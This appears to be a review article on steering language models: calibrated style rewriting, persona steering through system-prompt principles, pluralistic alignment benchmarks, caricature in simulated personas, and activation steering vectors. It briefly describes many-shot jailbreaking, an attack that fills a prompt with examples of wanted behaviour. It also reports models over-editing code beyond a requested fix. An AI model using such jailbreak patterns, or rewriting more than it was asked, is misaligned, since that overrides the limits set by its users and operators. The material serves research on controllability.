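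Simply asking has worked better in programming. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) studied models that rewrite far more of a program than a bug fix requires. The rewritten code can still pass its tests, so a check for correctness doesn't detect the problem, much as a check for difficulty doesn't detect a change in formality. Explicit instructions to preserve the original substantially reduced the excess editing for most models. Such instructions may work better for code because a bug usually sits in a few lines and a model can leave the others untouched, whereas making a paragraph harder to read means changing the same words that make it formal or informal.

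Another remedy, which takes more computation, is to ask repeatedly and keep the attempt with the lowest steering error. With four attempts, Llama-3.1-8B reached a median error of 0.404, lower than any model's median with one attempt, including GPT-4.1's. So even a small model can produce better rewrites than it usually does, which in the terms of Vafa and colleagues points to a problem of steerability more than of producibility. But each doubling of the number of attempts, up to 128, reduced the median error by at most 0.031. The method also needs a formula for choosing the best attempt, and most writers don't have one for the tone they want.

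The third remedy was reinforcement learning, in which the model rewrites each text many times and training makes high-reward rewrites more likely. The reward was the negative of the steering error. To keep the problem simple, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B only on difficulty and formality, and each request specified a change in one of the two. They tested it on 1,024 requests about texts it hadn't seen. These results are averages in two dimensions, so they aren't comparable with the medians above.

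| Llama-3.1-8B | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 attempts | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Reward for calibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Reward for avoiding side effects only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |
| Reward for low steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

Training on the full reward cut the steering error by 60%, and one attempt by the trained model was better than the best of 128 attempts by the original. Nearly all of the improvement was in calibration. Orthogonality went up slightly, from 0.147 to 0.160.

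The untrained model's average orthogonality in that comparison is misleadingly low because it returned the source text unchanged in 135 of the 1,024 cases. A copy has no side effects, so it scores 0 on orthogonality, even though it makes none of the requested changes and scores 1 on miscalibration. Without those copies, the untrained model's average orthogonality would be about 0.17. The trained model never returned a copy, changed the texts much more, and produced side effects at about the same rate relative to the distance it moved them.

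When the researchers rewarded only calibration, side effects more than doubled. When they rewarded only the absence of side effects, side effects almost vanished, but miscalibration rose to 1.463, which is worse than copying. Training can evidently change either measure a lot, but it is difficult to improve both at once.

In one of the paper's examples, the task is to make a Reddit post that begins "well this happened last night past midnight" both more formal and easier to read. The untrained model wrote, "The aforementioned incident transpired last night, subsequent to the stroke of midnight." Its long words made the text more formal but raised the difficulty from roughly sixth-grade to thirteenth-grade level. The trained model also used longer words, but it succeeded in making the text easier to read by cutting the average sentence from 22.5 words to 12.5.

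Chang and colleagues chose this example because it showed the largest improvement in the test, and the averages are less encouraging. Before training, orthogonality was 0.330 for requests to move difficulty and formality apart and 0.216 for requests to move them together. After training, they were 0.317 and 0.322. The gap closed almost entirely because results got worse on the easier requests, those to move the two together. The copies may explain part of this, since they lowered the earlier figures. The researchers interpret the closing of the gap as a sign that the model had learned to control the attributes independently, but it is weak evidence for that.

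### Whether instruction following is a kind of steerability

Researchers disagree about how steerability relates to instruction following. Chen and colleagues count instruction following as the most basic form of steerability. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) defines steerability as the capacity to adhere to a broad range of user-specified goals, which also seems to include instruction following. Chang, Wiens and colleagues (2024) separated the two in *Measuring Steerability in Large Language Models*, an early version of the rewriting study, and argued that progress in instruction following may not improve steerability.

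These researchers separate steerability from instruction following partly because a pass/fail test of instruction following doesn't measure precision or any attribute that the instruction didn't mention. The rewrite at (0.5, 0.6) in the example above follows its instruction but is still poorly steered. Their other reason is that a model can do well on a benchmark of common instructions and fail on uncommon ones, whereas they define steerability as an average over all the combinations a user might want.

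Some evidence suggests that steerability and instruction following differ in practice as well as by definition. In the rewriting study, larger models were better at changing the requested attributes by the right amount, but hardly any better at leaving the others unchanged. Xu and colleagues, whose benchmark states each target at three levels of detail, found that control often got worse as the targets became more detailed. A coarse check would miss both problems. But the rewriting study doesn't compare its results with the same models' scores on an instruction-following benchmark, so it doesn't show directly how well one score predicts the other.

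A defender of the broader definition can reasonably argue that steerability is just instruction following, graded more carefully. The default prompt included an instruction not to change anything else, so a rewrite that came back more formal violated an explicit instruction and would have failed a sufficiently strict test of instruction following.

This is right about the prompts in the experiment, but real requests are rarely so complete. Somebody who asks for a simpler version of a letter to a bereaved customer doesn't add that it should stay kind, keep the same length and avoid slang. A request could hardly list everything that should stay the same, and a model that changes something unlisted hasn't disobeyed it. Steerability can also involve controls other than instructions, such as a slider or a steering vector. It seems most useful to treat instruction following as necessary for steerability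 by prompting, but not sufficient.

*DIAL* (2026) uses "steerable" to mean that the user can control how strongly a model follows an instruction. In one example, the request is "Remind me to drink water", the instruction is "Write like Shakespeare", and the user chooses how Shakespearean the reminder should be. A model that always followed instructions as strongly as possible would do well on most tests of instruction following but would lack this kind of steerability.

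### Whether the formulas measure the right things

Another of the paper's examples shows how crude the four formulas are. The trained model was asked to make a news article much more informal. The article was about Natalia Kills, a singer who lost her job as a judge on a talent show, and the model's version begins, "So like Natalia Kills is just totally getting roasted on Twitter right now". The text's formality score fell from 56.7 to 39.4, largely because the model had added many adverbs and interjections. The formula doesn't measure slang itself, so training on it encourages filler. The reading grade rose from 9.9 to 12.6 because the average sentence grew from 23 words to 33. This counts as a side effect, though few readers would find the new version harder than the article.

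Other researchers have doubts about the Flesch-Kincaid grade in particular. Panigrahi and August (2026), in *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, cite three studies that found readability scores of this kind unreliable as a measure of complexity. *CANVAS* (2026), which had three models describe artworks, found that the models reached their reading scores in different ways. GPT-5 Mini wrote long sentences of short words, and Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote shorter sentences of longer words. A single score can't show whether a reader is struggling with long sentences or long words. The score also depends on the software that counts the syllables, although this matters less when the same software scores every text, as in the rewriting study.

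Chang and colleagues checked their formulas against a language model that compared each source text with its rewrite. The model agreed with the formula on which text was longer in 84% of cases, which was more formal or harder to read in 73%, and which had the more varied vocabulary in 67%. Guessing would give about 50%. The agreement is only moderate, but the model was the small Llama-3.1-8B, so its own errors may explain some of the disagreement.

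The main finding seems unlikely to be a product of the formulas, which would be a more serious problem. A study with a quite different method found something similar. In *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026) asked models with 11 to 14 billion parameters for texts at five levels of a trait, such as humour or politeness, and had GPT-4.1 rank the results. They then asked for two traits at once. When Llama wrote arguments at five levels of formality, the correlation between the requested and the judged order was 0.92. It fell to 0.56 when the prompt also specified a fixed level of assertiveness, and to 0.41 when the requested assertiveness varied at random. The other two models did much better with this pair, and Qwen's correlation fell only from 0.99 to 0.94. They had more trouble with some other pairs. For example, Gemma's correlation for persuasiveness in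 stories fell from 0.97 to about 0.7 when the prompt also asked for a level of humour.

Like prompting, methods that change a model's activations can have side effects. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) found that these methods generally did more unintended damage when applied more strongly.

A worse problem may be that the formulas can't detect some side effects of a rewrite. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026) tested whether language models detect when a rewrite alters the strength of a claim. In one case, "We often mistake familiarity for understanding" became "We always mistake familiarity for understanding". This turns a cautious claim into a universal one, but the scores for difficulty, formality and length stay the same because both sentences have the same number of words and syllables, and "often" and "always" are both adverbs.

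Replacing the formulas with a model as judge wouldn't necessarily help. One judge, a DeepSeek model, rejected the change from "often" to "always" when it was the only edit, but approved it inside a broader rewrite, even though its explanation mentioned the change. Across four judges, putting the altered claim in a broader rewrite raised the rate of wrong approvals by 23 to 60 percentage points. A checklist reduced the rate sharply. Three of the judges then approved at most one altered passage each, but the fourth still approved 19 of 80. A judge may therefore need to know which side effects to look for, much as someone choosing formulas does.

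### Whether good prose links the attributes anyway

A human editor asked to make a text more difficult would probably also make it more formal, and the client might be pleased. If difficulty and formality belong together in good prose, a measure of orthogonality treats competent writing as an error.

Some researchers take roughly this view of linked attributes. *DLM-SWAI* (2026) describes a method for steering a text's reading level, in which versions at more advanced levels are also phrased more formally. The paper treats such differences as intended, because the method learned from articles that people had rewritten for readers at different levels. *Casual as an Anchor* (2026) found that making a text formal also softens its sentiment, and explains this as a natural feature of language. Formal English favors politeness and distance over emotion, so a furious complaint tends to sound less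 angry when it is made formal. The paper adds that some practical uses call for care, presumably including formal complaints that are meant to sound furious.

This objection is strongest against the orthogonality scores for ordinary requests. Someone who says only "make it harder to read" hasn't mentioned formality, so the usual combination is a reasonable guess. The objection is much weaker when the user has specified both. A hospital leaflet ought to be formal and easy to read, and the script of a philosophy podcast might be casual and difficult. Requests like these gave the higher error of 0.535, which convention doesn't justify, because the user has asked for an exception to it.

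It is also unclear how much of the link comes from the language and how much from the models. Chang and colleagues looked at 128 rewrites per request by Llama-3.1-8B and removed the variation that the source text and the instruction could explain. In the remaining variation, many of the correlations between attributes had the opposite sign from those in the source texts, so the model wasn't simply reproducing the patterns of its sources. They call this analysis preliminary, and it covers one small model. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) compared models' writing with human originals on a richer set of stylistic dimensions. The models tended to shift the style in similar directions, but some reproduced the originals very closely. If some models can avoid this shift, it probably comes more from how developers train models than from English itself.

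### Tests of newer models

The newest models in the rewriting study date from the first half of 2025, and nobody seems to have repeated it on models released in 2026. The study by Panigrahi and August comes closest to an update. They tested GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, all from the second half of 2025. They gave each model 98 scientific questions with expert answers and asked for five versions of every answer, for readers ranging from a college student to a senior researcher. Then they checked whether the share of unfamiliar words, the number of separate facts and the length all increased at every step.

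GPT-5.1 made each version longer than the last for 98% of the questions, but it increased the share of unfamiliar words at every step for only 5%, and all three measures for 3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning did best on all three together, increasing them at every step for 17%. The models usually made the junior PhD student's version more technical than the college student's, but were less consistent at later levels. Between the last two levels, GPT-5.1 increased the share of unfamiliar words for only 28% of the questions, so most of its answers for senior researchers were longer and less technical than those for postdocs.

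Part of the problem was that the audiences were so alike. When they ranged from a child to an expert, Claude Sonnet 4.5 increased all three measures at every step for about a third of the questions, with or without extended reasoning. A senior researcher also may not need more jargon than a postdoc. But 10 of the 16 people who tried the system with a slider, using answers from GPT-5 mini, said the levels should be more distinct.

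The prompts named an audience and left the model to decide which attributes to change, so the results don't measure miscalibration or orthogonality. They do suggest that the newer models still had trouble with fine gradations of style. A check for length would have passed an answer for a senior researcher that was longer but less technical.

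## Moving a model's persona away from its baseline by prompting

A request for a persona has no source text, unlike the requests in the rewriting study, so the model starts from its own default character, which differs between models. Miehling and colleagues measured that default in six models from Meta, IBM and Microsoft, then tested how far a few sentences in the system prompt could move it.

### Principles and yes/no questions

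The researchers used an Anthropic dataset of short first-person statements, each expressing a trait or its opposite. For example, "It is important to be kind" expresses agreeableness, and "I am cold and aloof" expresses the opposite. They used 32 persona dimensions that had plenty of clear statements in both directions, including extraversion, narcissism, appetite for risk, interest in art, political conservatism and belief in utilitarianism. For each direction, they set aside 100 statements for steering and another 200 for testing, so the test questions never repeated statements from the prompt.

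To steer a model, the researchers began the system prompt with "You abide by the following principles" and listed one or more statements. A prompt for conscientiousness might include a principle about keeping organised and clean. The researchers would then ask whether the model would say that it takes a haphazard approach to tasks, and count "no" as the conscientious answer. For half the questions, "yes" was the answer that matched the trait, so a model couldn't score well by always disagreeing or always agreeing. The researchers recorded whichever of "yes" and "no" the model gave the higher probability as the next word.

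A model's profile estimates, from its answers on each dimension, how likely it is to answer in the positive direction. The profile is a probability distribution, because a limited number of answers leaves some uncertainty. Without steering, Meta's llama-3-8b-instruct averaged 0.98 for agreeableness, 0.71 for extraversion and 0.27 for psychopathy.

### The steerability index

The researchers used the Wasserstein distance to measure how far a profile moves. If each distribution is a heap of sand, this distance is the least work needed to turn one heap into the other, counting both how much sand moves and how far. If each distribution is a single point, it is the gap between the two points.

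Let p be a model's baseline profile on one dimension, and p₊ its profile after a prompt that pushes it up. Let T be the profile of a model that gives every answer in the positive direction, and B the profile of one that gives every answer in the negative direction. If W is the Wasserstein distance, the upward steerability index is

γ₊ = [W(p, T) − W(p₊, T)] ÷ W(T, B)

W(p, T) is the distance from the baseline to the top of the scale, which the researchers call the steering capacity. Subtracting the distance that remains after steering gives the distance the model moved toward T, and dividing by the length of the whole scale keeps the index between −1 and 1. The downward index, γ₋, measures distances to B instead. A negative value of either index means the model moved away from the requested end.

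Suppose the profiles are single points on a scale from 0 to 1, and a model's baseline is 0.7. If a prompt raises it to 0.8, its distance from the top falls from 0.3 to 0.2, so γ₊ = (0.3 − 0.2) ÷ 1 = 0.1. If a prompt lowers it to 0.3, its distance from the bottom falls from 0.7 to 0.3, so γ₋ = (0.7 − 0.3) ÷ 1 = 0.4. Treating profiles as points changes the result little, because the distance from a real profile to either end of the scale is essentially a difference between averages.

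### Lack of room and resistance

The model in this example moved four times as far down as up, but it also had more room below. It covered a third of the available distance upward (0.1 out of 0.3) and 57% downward (0.4 out of 0.7). So the lack of room above explains only part of the asymmetry, and the model was also harder to move up than down. With a baseline of 0.95, the upward index could not exceed 0.05, however well the model followed the prompt.

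Miehling and colleagues describe their index as relative to the steering capacity, but the formula divides by the whole scale. A low index can therefore mean either that the model was hard to steer or that its baseline was already near the end of the scale.

With one steering statement, llama-3-8b-instruct averaged 0.22 upward and 0.56 downward, while IBM's granite-7b-lab averaged 0.05 upward and 0.16 downward. The researchers conclude that models tend to be easier to steer downward, and that the baseline is a large part of the reason.

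The models' baselines help to separate limited room from resistance. Across the 32 dimensions, llama-3-8b-instruct's unsteered profile averages about 0.75, which leaves 0.25 of the scale above it and 0.75 below. One statement therefore moved it through nearly nine-tenths of the room above and about three-quarters of the room below, so its asymmetry comes mostly from having less room to move up. The average baseline of granite-7b-lab is about 0.68, which gave it more room to move up, yet it covered only about a sixth of the distance upward and a quarter downward, which looks like resistance in both directions. These fractions are rough because the published indices average four groups of dimensions, while the baselines cover all 32.

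*Psychological Steering in LLMs*, a 2025 evaluation of several steering methods, found the same ceiling. Models already scored close to the maximum for openness before any steering, so steering could raise the score only slightly. They also started out highly agreeable and low in neuroticism, probably because of post-training. A user who asks such a model to be more agreeable may see hardly any change, even if the model is easy to steer toward being less agreeable.

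### When more statements don't help

Adding more principles to the prompt usually moved a model further, but with diminishing returns. The more advanced models plateaued sooner. Miehling and colleagues suggest that these models can infer what the user wants from the first few statements, which makes the rest redundant.

In some cases extra statements moved a model back towards its baseline, most noticeably with Microsoft's phi-3-medium. One possible reason, which the researchers suggest but didn't test, is that a long list of in-character statements resembles many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that fills a prompt with examples of the behaviour an attacker wants. A model with defences against the attack might also resist the list.

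Longer, more detailed descriptions can also make different personas more alike. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (Bhattacharyya and Singla, 2026) found this effect consistently in both the models' internal representations and their behaviour. The extra detail often made the models worse at simulating real people. But these descriptions combined many attributes, whereas the IBM prompts repeated a single trait in different words, so the two effects may have different causes.

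### Why one persona may not be enough

Alignment researchers care about these measurements because people with conflicting values use the same models. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) describes three ways a model might accommodate them. Suppose someone asks whether it is wrong to eat meat. An "Overton pluralistic" model gives all the reasonable answers. A "distributionally pluralistic" model gives each answer as often as some population would, so if a tenth of a country thinks it is wrong, the model gives that answer a tenth of the time. A "steerably pluralistic" model answers from a particular perspective on request, such as a Jain's or a utilitarian's.

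A model is steerably pluralistic if, given a question and an attribute, its answer faithfully reflects that attribute. The attribute can be a culture, a school of thought or a single value. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) also counts personalisation as steerable pluralism, since it steers a model to one user's values.

Sorensen and colleagues worry about models aligned so heavily to one outlook that they can't adopt another, which makes them of little use to people who don't share it. They cite evidence that many language models lean towards the perspectives of wealthy, liberal, white American men. The IBM baselines fit the liberal part of this description, since all six models scored at least 0.92 for political liberalism and none scored above 0.67 for conservatism.

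Under steerable pluralism, somebody still has to decide which perspectives a model may adopt. Sorensen and colleagues give hate speech as an example of something developers may want to exclude. They also warn that steering a model toward a broad attribute, such as a nationality, can reduce the people it describes to a stereotype.

### Speaking for an online community

STEER-BENCH uses pairs of contrasting Reddit forums to measure a limited form of steerable pluralism. Chen and colleagues collected posts and comments from 2024 and identified topics that both forums in a pair discussed. For each topic, they repeatedly gave GPT-4o 50 comments from each forum, with the forums' names hidden, and had it write sample answers and multiple-choice questions. This produced 5,552 questions across 19 subject areas, from diet to abortion.

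A typical prompt contained 12 sample answers from one forum on the same topic as the question. For nearly all the models, these worked better than samples on other topics. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best with only the forum's name and no samples, which suggests that they could already predict its members' views fairly well. Most of the models that the researchers also fine-tuned did better with samples in the prompt than after training on them. Qwen-2.5-14B, for example, scored 61% with prompting and 57% after fine-tuning.

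The best overall score was about 65%, but scores varied widely by subject. The top models exceeded 70% on diet, religion and self-improvement, where the communities have clear norms. All the models did worse on music and technology, perhaps because it is harder to predict a person's other opinions from a taste for classical music than from their religion. On abortion, Qwen-2.5-32B scored 81% and the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B scored 28%.

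The human score of 81% is uncertain because the abstract presents it as accuracy, while the body of the paper reports 0.815 as Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance. The annotators chose between two options, so a kappa of 0.815 would mean that they agreed with the answer key, which GPT-4o wrote, about 91% of the time. If so, the gap between people and models is wider than the abstract suggests. The answer key may also favour models that resemble GPT-4o.

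### Personas with unusual combinations of traits

In *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, Liu, Diab and Fried (2024) call a persona "incongruous" if one of its traits makes another less likely, as with a liberal who supports higher military spending. They found that 44.5% of Americans who call themselves liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly associated with the other side.

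One study used survey data to create personas that each paired an identity with an opinion on politics, race or gender, then asked seven models to write statements from each persona's point of view. GPT-4 judged whether each statement supported the assigned opinion or its opposite, and its judgments agreed well with those of human judges (kappa of 0.81). The steerability score is the percentage of statements that supported the assigned opinion.

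| Topic | No identity | Congruous persona | Incongruous persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 91.6 | 92.5 | 75.9 |
| Race | 89.3 | 89.1 | 81.2 |
| Gender | 83.8 | 82.8 | 78.1 |

On average, the models scored 9.7 points lower for incongruous personas than for congruous ones. The column without an identity shows that the models could usually argue for a political opinion when the prompt mentioned nothing else about the speaker, so the opinion itself wasn't the difficulty. When the prompt added an identity that didn't match, they sometimes wrote what a typical member of that group would say instead of arguing for the specified opinion.

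These models date from 2023 or early 2024, and the strongest, GPT-3.5 Turbo, had a large gap only for politics. It was also the most steerable of the seven, but its statements for any one persona were the least varied. Liu and colleagues found a similar trade-off in models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to guide training. These models expressed the assigned opinion more reliably but with a narrower range of views.

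Stereotypes might affect a model's tone in the same way. It may be easier to get a model to write as a cheerful nursery teacher than as a curt one. This experiment can't show whether that's true, because the assigned traits were opinions and GPT-4 classified statements only by which side they took.

### Yes/no answers and free writing

Most people want a persona that can write, but one that gives the right yes/no answers may not write in character. Miehling and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They chose yes/no questions to keep a judge's biases out of the results, much the same reason that Chang and colleagues chose formulas.

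The paper also includes a few open questions put to llama-3-8b-instruct. Asked whether it often starts arguments, the unsteered model said that, as an AI assistant, it doesn't have personal interactions. When the prompt included one principle about ignoring other people's needs, it replied, "Yeah! I love to stir the pot". GPT-4o judged the reply with three such principles to be less agreeable than the replies with fewer, as the index would predict, though this example covers only one trait in one model.

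There is some evidence that multiple-choice and free-writing results can differ. Liu and colleagues recorded which side of each issue a model chose in a multiple-choice survey, then checked whether the model was easier to steer towards that side in free writing. This was true in only 51.5% of cases, about what chance would produce. The survey answers came from unsteered models, so the finding doesn't directly undermine the IBM results, but it suggests that a baseline from survey questions is a poor guide to how far steering will change a model's prose.

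A persona's consistency also depends on the task. In *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens gave models the same personas for surveys, essays, social media posts and conversations, and found more consistent behaviour in the more structured tasks. Yes/no questions are highly structured, so they may make a persona look more consistent than an essay would.

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, found different failures in surveys and in free writing, including two in free writing that would not appear in yes/no answers. They gave eight models 1,144 personas with 26 attributes each. When the models introduced themselves in character, they mentioned their gender 89% of the time and their country 86%, but their age only 30% and their social class 23%. Qwen3-4B gave each persona a fairly consistent voice, but its introductions followed a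 template. MiniMax-M2-Her wrote more varied introductions, but three introductions by the same persona differed from each other almost as much as three by different personas.

### Caricature

A persona can also be recognisable because it is crude. *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) defines a caricature as a simulation that both individuates and exaggerates. A simulation individuates if readers can tell the persona's text from anybody else's, which is often desirable, and exaggerates if the persona's features crowd out the topic.

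They had GPT-4 write forum posts as different kinds of people and tested individuation by training a classifier to distinguish each persona's posts from those of an unspecified "person". To measure exaggeration, they constructed a scale with words typical of the persona at one end and words typical of the topic at the other. If s is the average position of the persona's posts about the topic, then

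exaggeration = (s − s₀) ÷ (s₁ − s₀)

Here s₀ is the position of an unspecified person's posts about the topic, and s₁ is the position of the persona's posts when the prompt gives no topic. A score of 0 means that the persona's posts are as much about the topic as the unspecified person's, and a score of 1 means that they are no more about it than if the prompt had given no topic. For example, when the topic was computers and electronics, GPT-4's nonbinary person wrote mostly about identity and activism.

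Nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas had the highest exaggeration scores in these posts. Broad topics such as health produced more caricature than specific ones, so asking a more specific question may reduce it. The score doesn't detect every stereotype. GPT-4's "woman" persona scored low, but it praised a new vacuum cleaner when given no topic.

Newer models still exaggerate when they play a persona. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models the demographic details of real survey respondents and asked them to answer as those people. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks among the real respondents, but up to 67% among the simulated ones. The more capable models stereotyped at least as strongly as the smallest, and often more. On American social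 attitudes, no model predicted individuals' answers better than a simple table of what people with the same demographics usually say.

A persona's identity can also have too little effect. When Xiao and colleagues had their personas judge ethical scenarios, political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variation in the answers. Identity may therefore strongly affect a model's answers to one kind of question and barely affect its answers to another.

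On personality questions, the same study found that the models that followed their personas most faithfully also exaggerated them most. When Qwen3-32B simulated a population, personas assigned a high level of a trait differed from those assigned a low level by an average of 13.7 standard deviations. Ordinary groups of people usually differ by less than half a standard deviation. The comparison is somewhat unfair because people sorted by the trait itself would also be far apart, though probably not by 13.7 standard deviations.

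This makes the steerability index harder to interpret, because the highest possible score goes to a model that gives every answer in the positive direction, without a single contrary opinion. Few agreeable people would answer 200 questions that way. Miehling and colleagues list caricature among the effects they didn't study, and suggest that a more varied set of statements might reduce it. A higher index means that the model moved further, but the resulting character may not be more believable.

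### Where style ends and opinion begins

The yes/no test measures dimensions of manner, such as extraversion, the same way it measures dimensions of belief, such as utilitarianism, by recording which statements a model endorses. It doesn't measure phrasing. It also scores only the dimension the prompt is meant to change, so it can't detect side effects like those the rewriting study measured.

In free writing, a model's tone can change along with the convictions it expresses. The principle about ignoring other people's needs contained no slang or exclamation marks, but the reply had both and included a claim to enjoy provoking people. A user who adds such a principle to make an assistant blunter may therefore make it hostile.

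*Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (2026) cites evidence that assigning a model an identity can affect how it responds to evidence, as well as its style. A model given a political persona could then weigh a study differently than it would without one, which would matter to someone who only wanted it to write like a partisan.

In other cases the change is shallower than it looks. *Justice After Identity* (2026) warns that a model can reproduce a group's vocabulary, attitudes and moral reasoning without the experience behind them. It recommends checking the average answers of simulated group members, how much the members differ from one another, and how they react when their identity is reversed. *Personascope*, a work in progress from 2026, found that the depth of a persona depends on the model and the method. For example, the Harry Potter villain Voldemort was a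 shallow persona in Claude when prompted with examples in the conversation, but a deep one in GPT-4.1 when prompted through the system prompt.

The definition of steerable pluralism doesn't require a model to change its voice. An answer is faithful to a perspective if it is consistent with that perspective or follows from it, so a model could give a Jain's answer and a utilitarian's in the same even, helpful prose. A novelist or an advertiser often needs the reverse, a new voice with the same facts and judgements. For that purpose, describing the voice itself, such as short sentences and no pleasantries, may be safer than naming a kind of person who might talk that way, though none of these studies compared the two approaches.

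## Setting tone through internal activations, compared with asking in the prompt

The persona experiments changed only the words a model reads. People who run a model on their own computers can also change the numbers it computes while it writes. Researchers have used this to make answers angrier, more casual or easier for a child to follow, without mentioning the new style in the prompt. They can set the strength of the change to any value, which is hard to do with a prompt, but the method works badly for detailed requests.

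### Activations and steering vectors

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it keeps a list of numbers called activations, and each layer of the model updates the list by adding to those numbers. Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, has 26 layers and 2,304 numbers per token (Billa, 2026, *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*). After the last layer, the model turns the list into a probability for each possible next token.

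Many researchers think that concepts such as formality correspond to directions in this space of numbers, an idea known as the linear representation hypothesis. If they are right, moving the activations along the correct direction should make the output more or less formal. The usual way to find the direction is to run a set of casual texts and a set of formal texts through the model, record the activations at one layer, average each set and subtract:

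v = mean activation on casual texts − mean activation on formal texts

The result, v, is the steering vector. While the model writes, the experimenter adds v to the activation h at that layer, multiplied by a strength α:

h′ = h + αv

Suppose a model's activation for each token had only two numbers. Two formal texts give (1, 5) and (3, 5), which average (2, 5). Two casual texts give (5, 2) and (7, 4), which average (6, 3). The steering vector is (6, 3) − (2, 5) = (4, −2). If the activation during a new answer is (3, 6), a strength of 0.5 changes it to (3, 6) + 0.5 × (4, −2) = (5, 5), which is closer to the casual texts. A strength of −0.5 changes it to (1, 7), which is farther from them.

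Texts differ in much besides formality. Averaging over many texts should cancel out differences in subject, but only if the formal and casual sets cover similar subjects. If the formal texts are contracts and the casual ones are about parties, the vector will also capture the difference between those subjects. *Causal-Steer* (Wang, Yao and Chen, 2026) calls this content pollution. To avoid it, the researchers train a small add-on to the model for each style, then run the same text through the model with and without the add-on. The subject is identical in both runs, so the difference in activations should mostly reflect style.

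Wang and colleagues used such a vector to make explanations simpler or more complex. With Qwen2.5-7B, the judged difficulty of the explanations ranged from 2.77 to 8.42, slightly wider than the range from a comparable vector made by plain averaging (2.85 to 8.00). But the simple explanations scored 6.85 for scientific accuracy, while the complex ones scored 8.59. The gap was larger with Llama 3.1, where the scores were 4.06 and 7.44. Any simplification loses some accuracy, but these drops are big for what a user might think of as a change of style.

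*Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) lists several other choices the experimenter has to make, including whether to record activations from prompts, answers or both, and whether to use the last token or an average over the whole text. These choices can matter a great deal. When Wang and colleagues stopped averaging over the tokens of the answer, the "complex" explanations scored lower for difficulty than the "simple" ones (4.26 against 4.73), so the control no longer worked.

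The same recipe produces vectors for character traits and for patterns of reasoning, which later sections cover.

### What readers noticed

*The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026) tested this kind of steering on emotional tone, with more than 7,000 ratings from 190 people. The researchers, at the German Aerospace Center, used about 54,000 labelled Reddit comments to make a vector for each of six emotions. They subtracted the average for the other categories from the average for the target emotion, then added the result at every layer of an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.

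The model then responded to 19 prompts, such as a request to comment on a customer's review of a business, at eight strengths from 0 to 0.35. Each participant read all the texts for one prompt, in random order, and rated how strongly each text conveyed each emotion, from 0 to 7. They also rated how comprehensible each text was.

| Target emotion | Average rating without steering | Average rating at strength 0.35 |
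|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.75 | 4.86 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 4.80 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.83 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 3.54 |
| Anger | 0.91 | 3.10 |
| Surprise | 1.47 | 1.18 |

Five of the six emotions became more intense as the strength rose, but joy peaked at 4.63 at a strength of 0.30 and then fell. The texts stayed about as comprehensible as before up to a strength of roughly 0.15, then became harder to follow, especially those steered towards disgust and surprise. The high ratings in the table therefore came from texts that had lost some clarity. The researchers recommend moderate strengths, set separately for each emotion.

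Steering toward surprise didn't work, and a shortage of examples doesn't explain why. The researchers had 5,839 comments expressing surprise and only 814 expressing fear, yet steering toward fear worked very well. The raters also hardly agreed with one another about surprise. Surprise may depend more on what happens in a text than on how the text sounds, but the study didn't test this.

Steering towards one emotion also increased others. Readers found that the angry texts also conveyed more disgust and sadness, and that the fearful ones conveyed more sadness. An automatic emotion classifier detected much less of this. These are side effects in Chang and colleagues' sense, though a human writer asked for anger might well produce some disgust too.

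The researchers argue that prompts don't give precise control over intensity, but they didn't have participants rate texts from a model that had only been prompted to sound afraid. Their results show that readers can perceive a vector's effect, but not whether a prompt would have worked better.

### Why strength is a dial only within a range

A dial for formality ought to make text steadily more formal as someone turns it up. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, worked out mathematically why it doesn't. In the last step before choosing a token, a model gives every possible token a score, and the token's probability is proportional to e raised to that score. In their simplified model, steering adds α × m to each score, where m is a fixed number that measures how strongly the vector favours that token. So

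p(α) ∝ p(0) × e^(αm)

where p(0) is the token's probability without steering. Suppose a model is about to greet somebody and has three options, and a casual vector favours "Hello" by 0, "Hi" by 2 and "Yo" by 3.

| Strength | "Hello" | "Hi" | "Yo" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2 | 9% | 50% | 41% |
| 3 | 1% | 31% | 69% |
| 5 | 0% | 6% | 94% |

As steering strength increases, the probability of "Hi" rises while it gains on "Hello", then falls as "Yo" overtakes both. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that the probability of nearly every token rises to a single peak and then falls. The exceptions are the tokens that the vector favours most, which keep rising, and those it favours least, which keep falling. Tokens that don't express the target concept peak earlier than those that do. At moderate strengths, the concept is therefore becoming more likely while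 the model still has a variety of words to choose from. At higher strengths, a few tokens dominate, as in the all-emoji answer described by Fan and colleagues.

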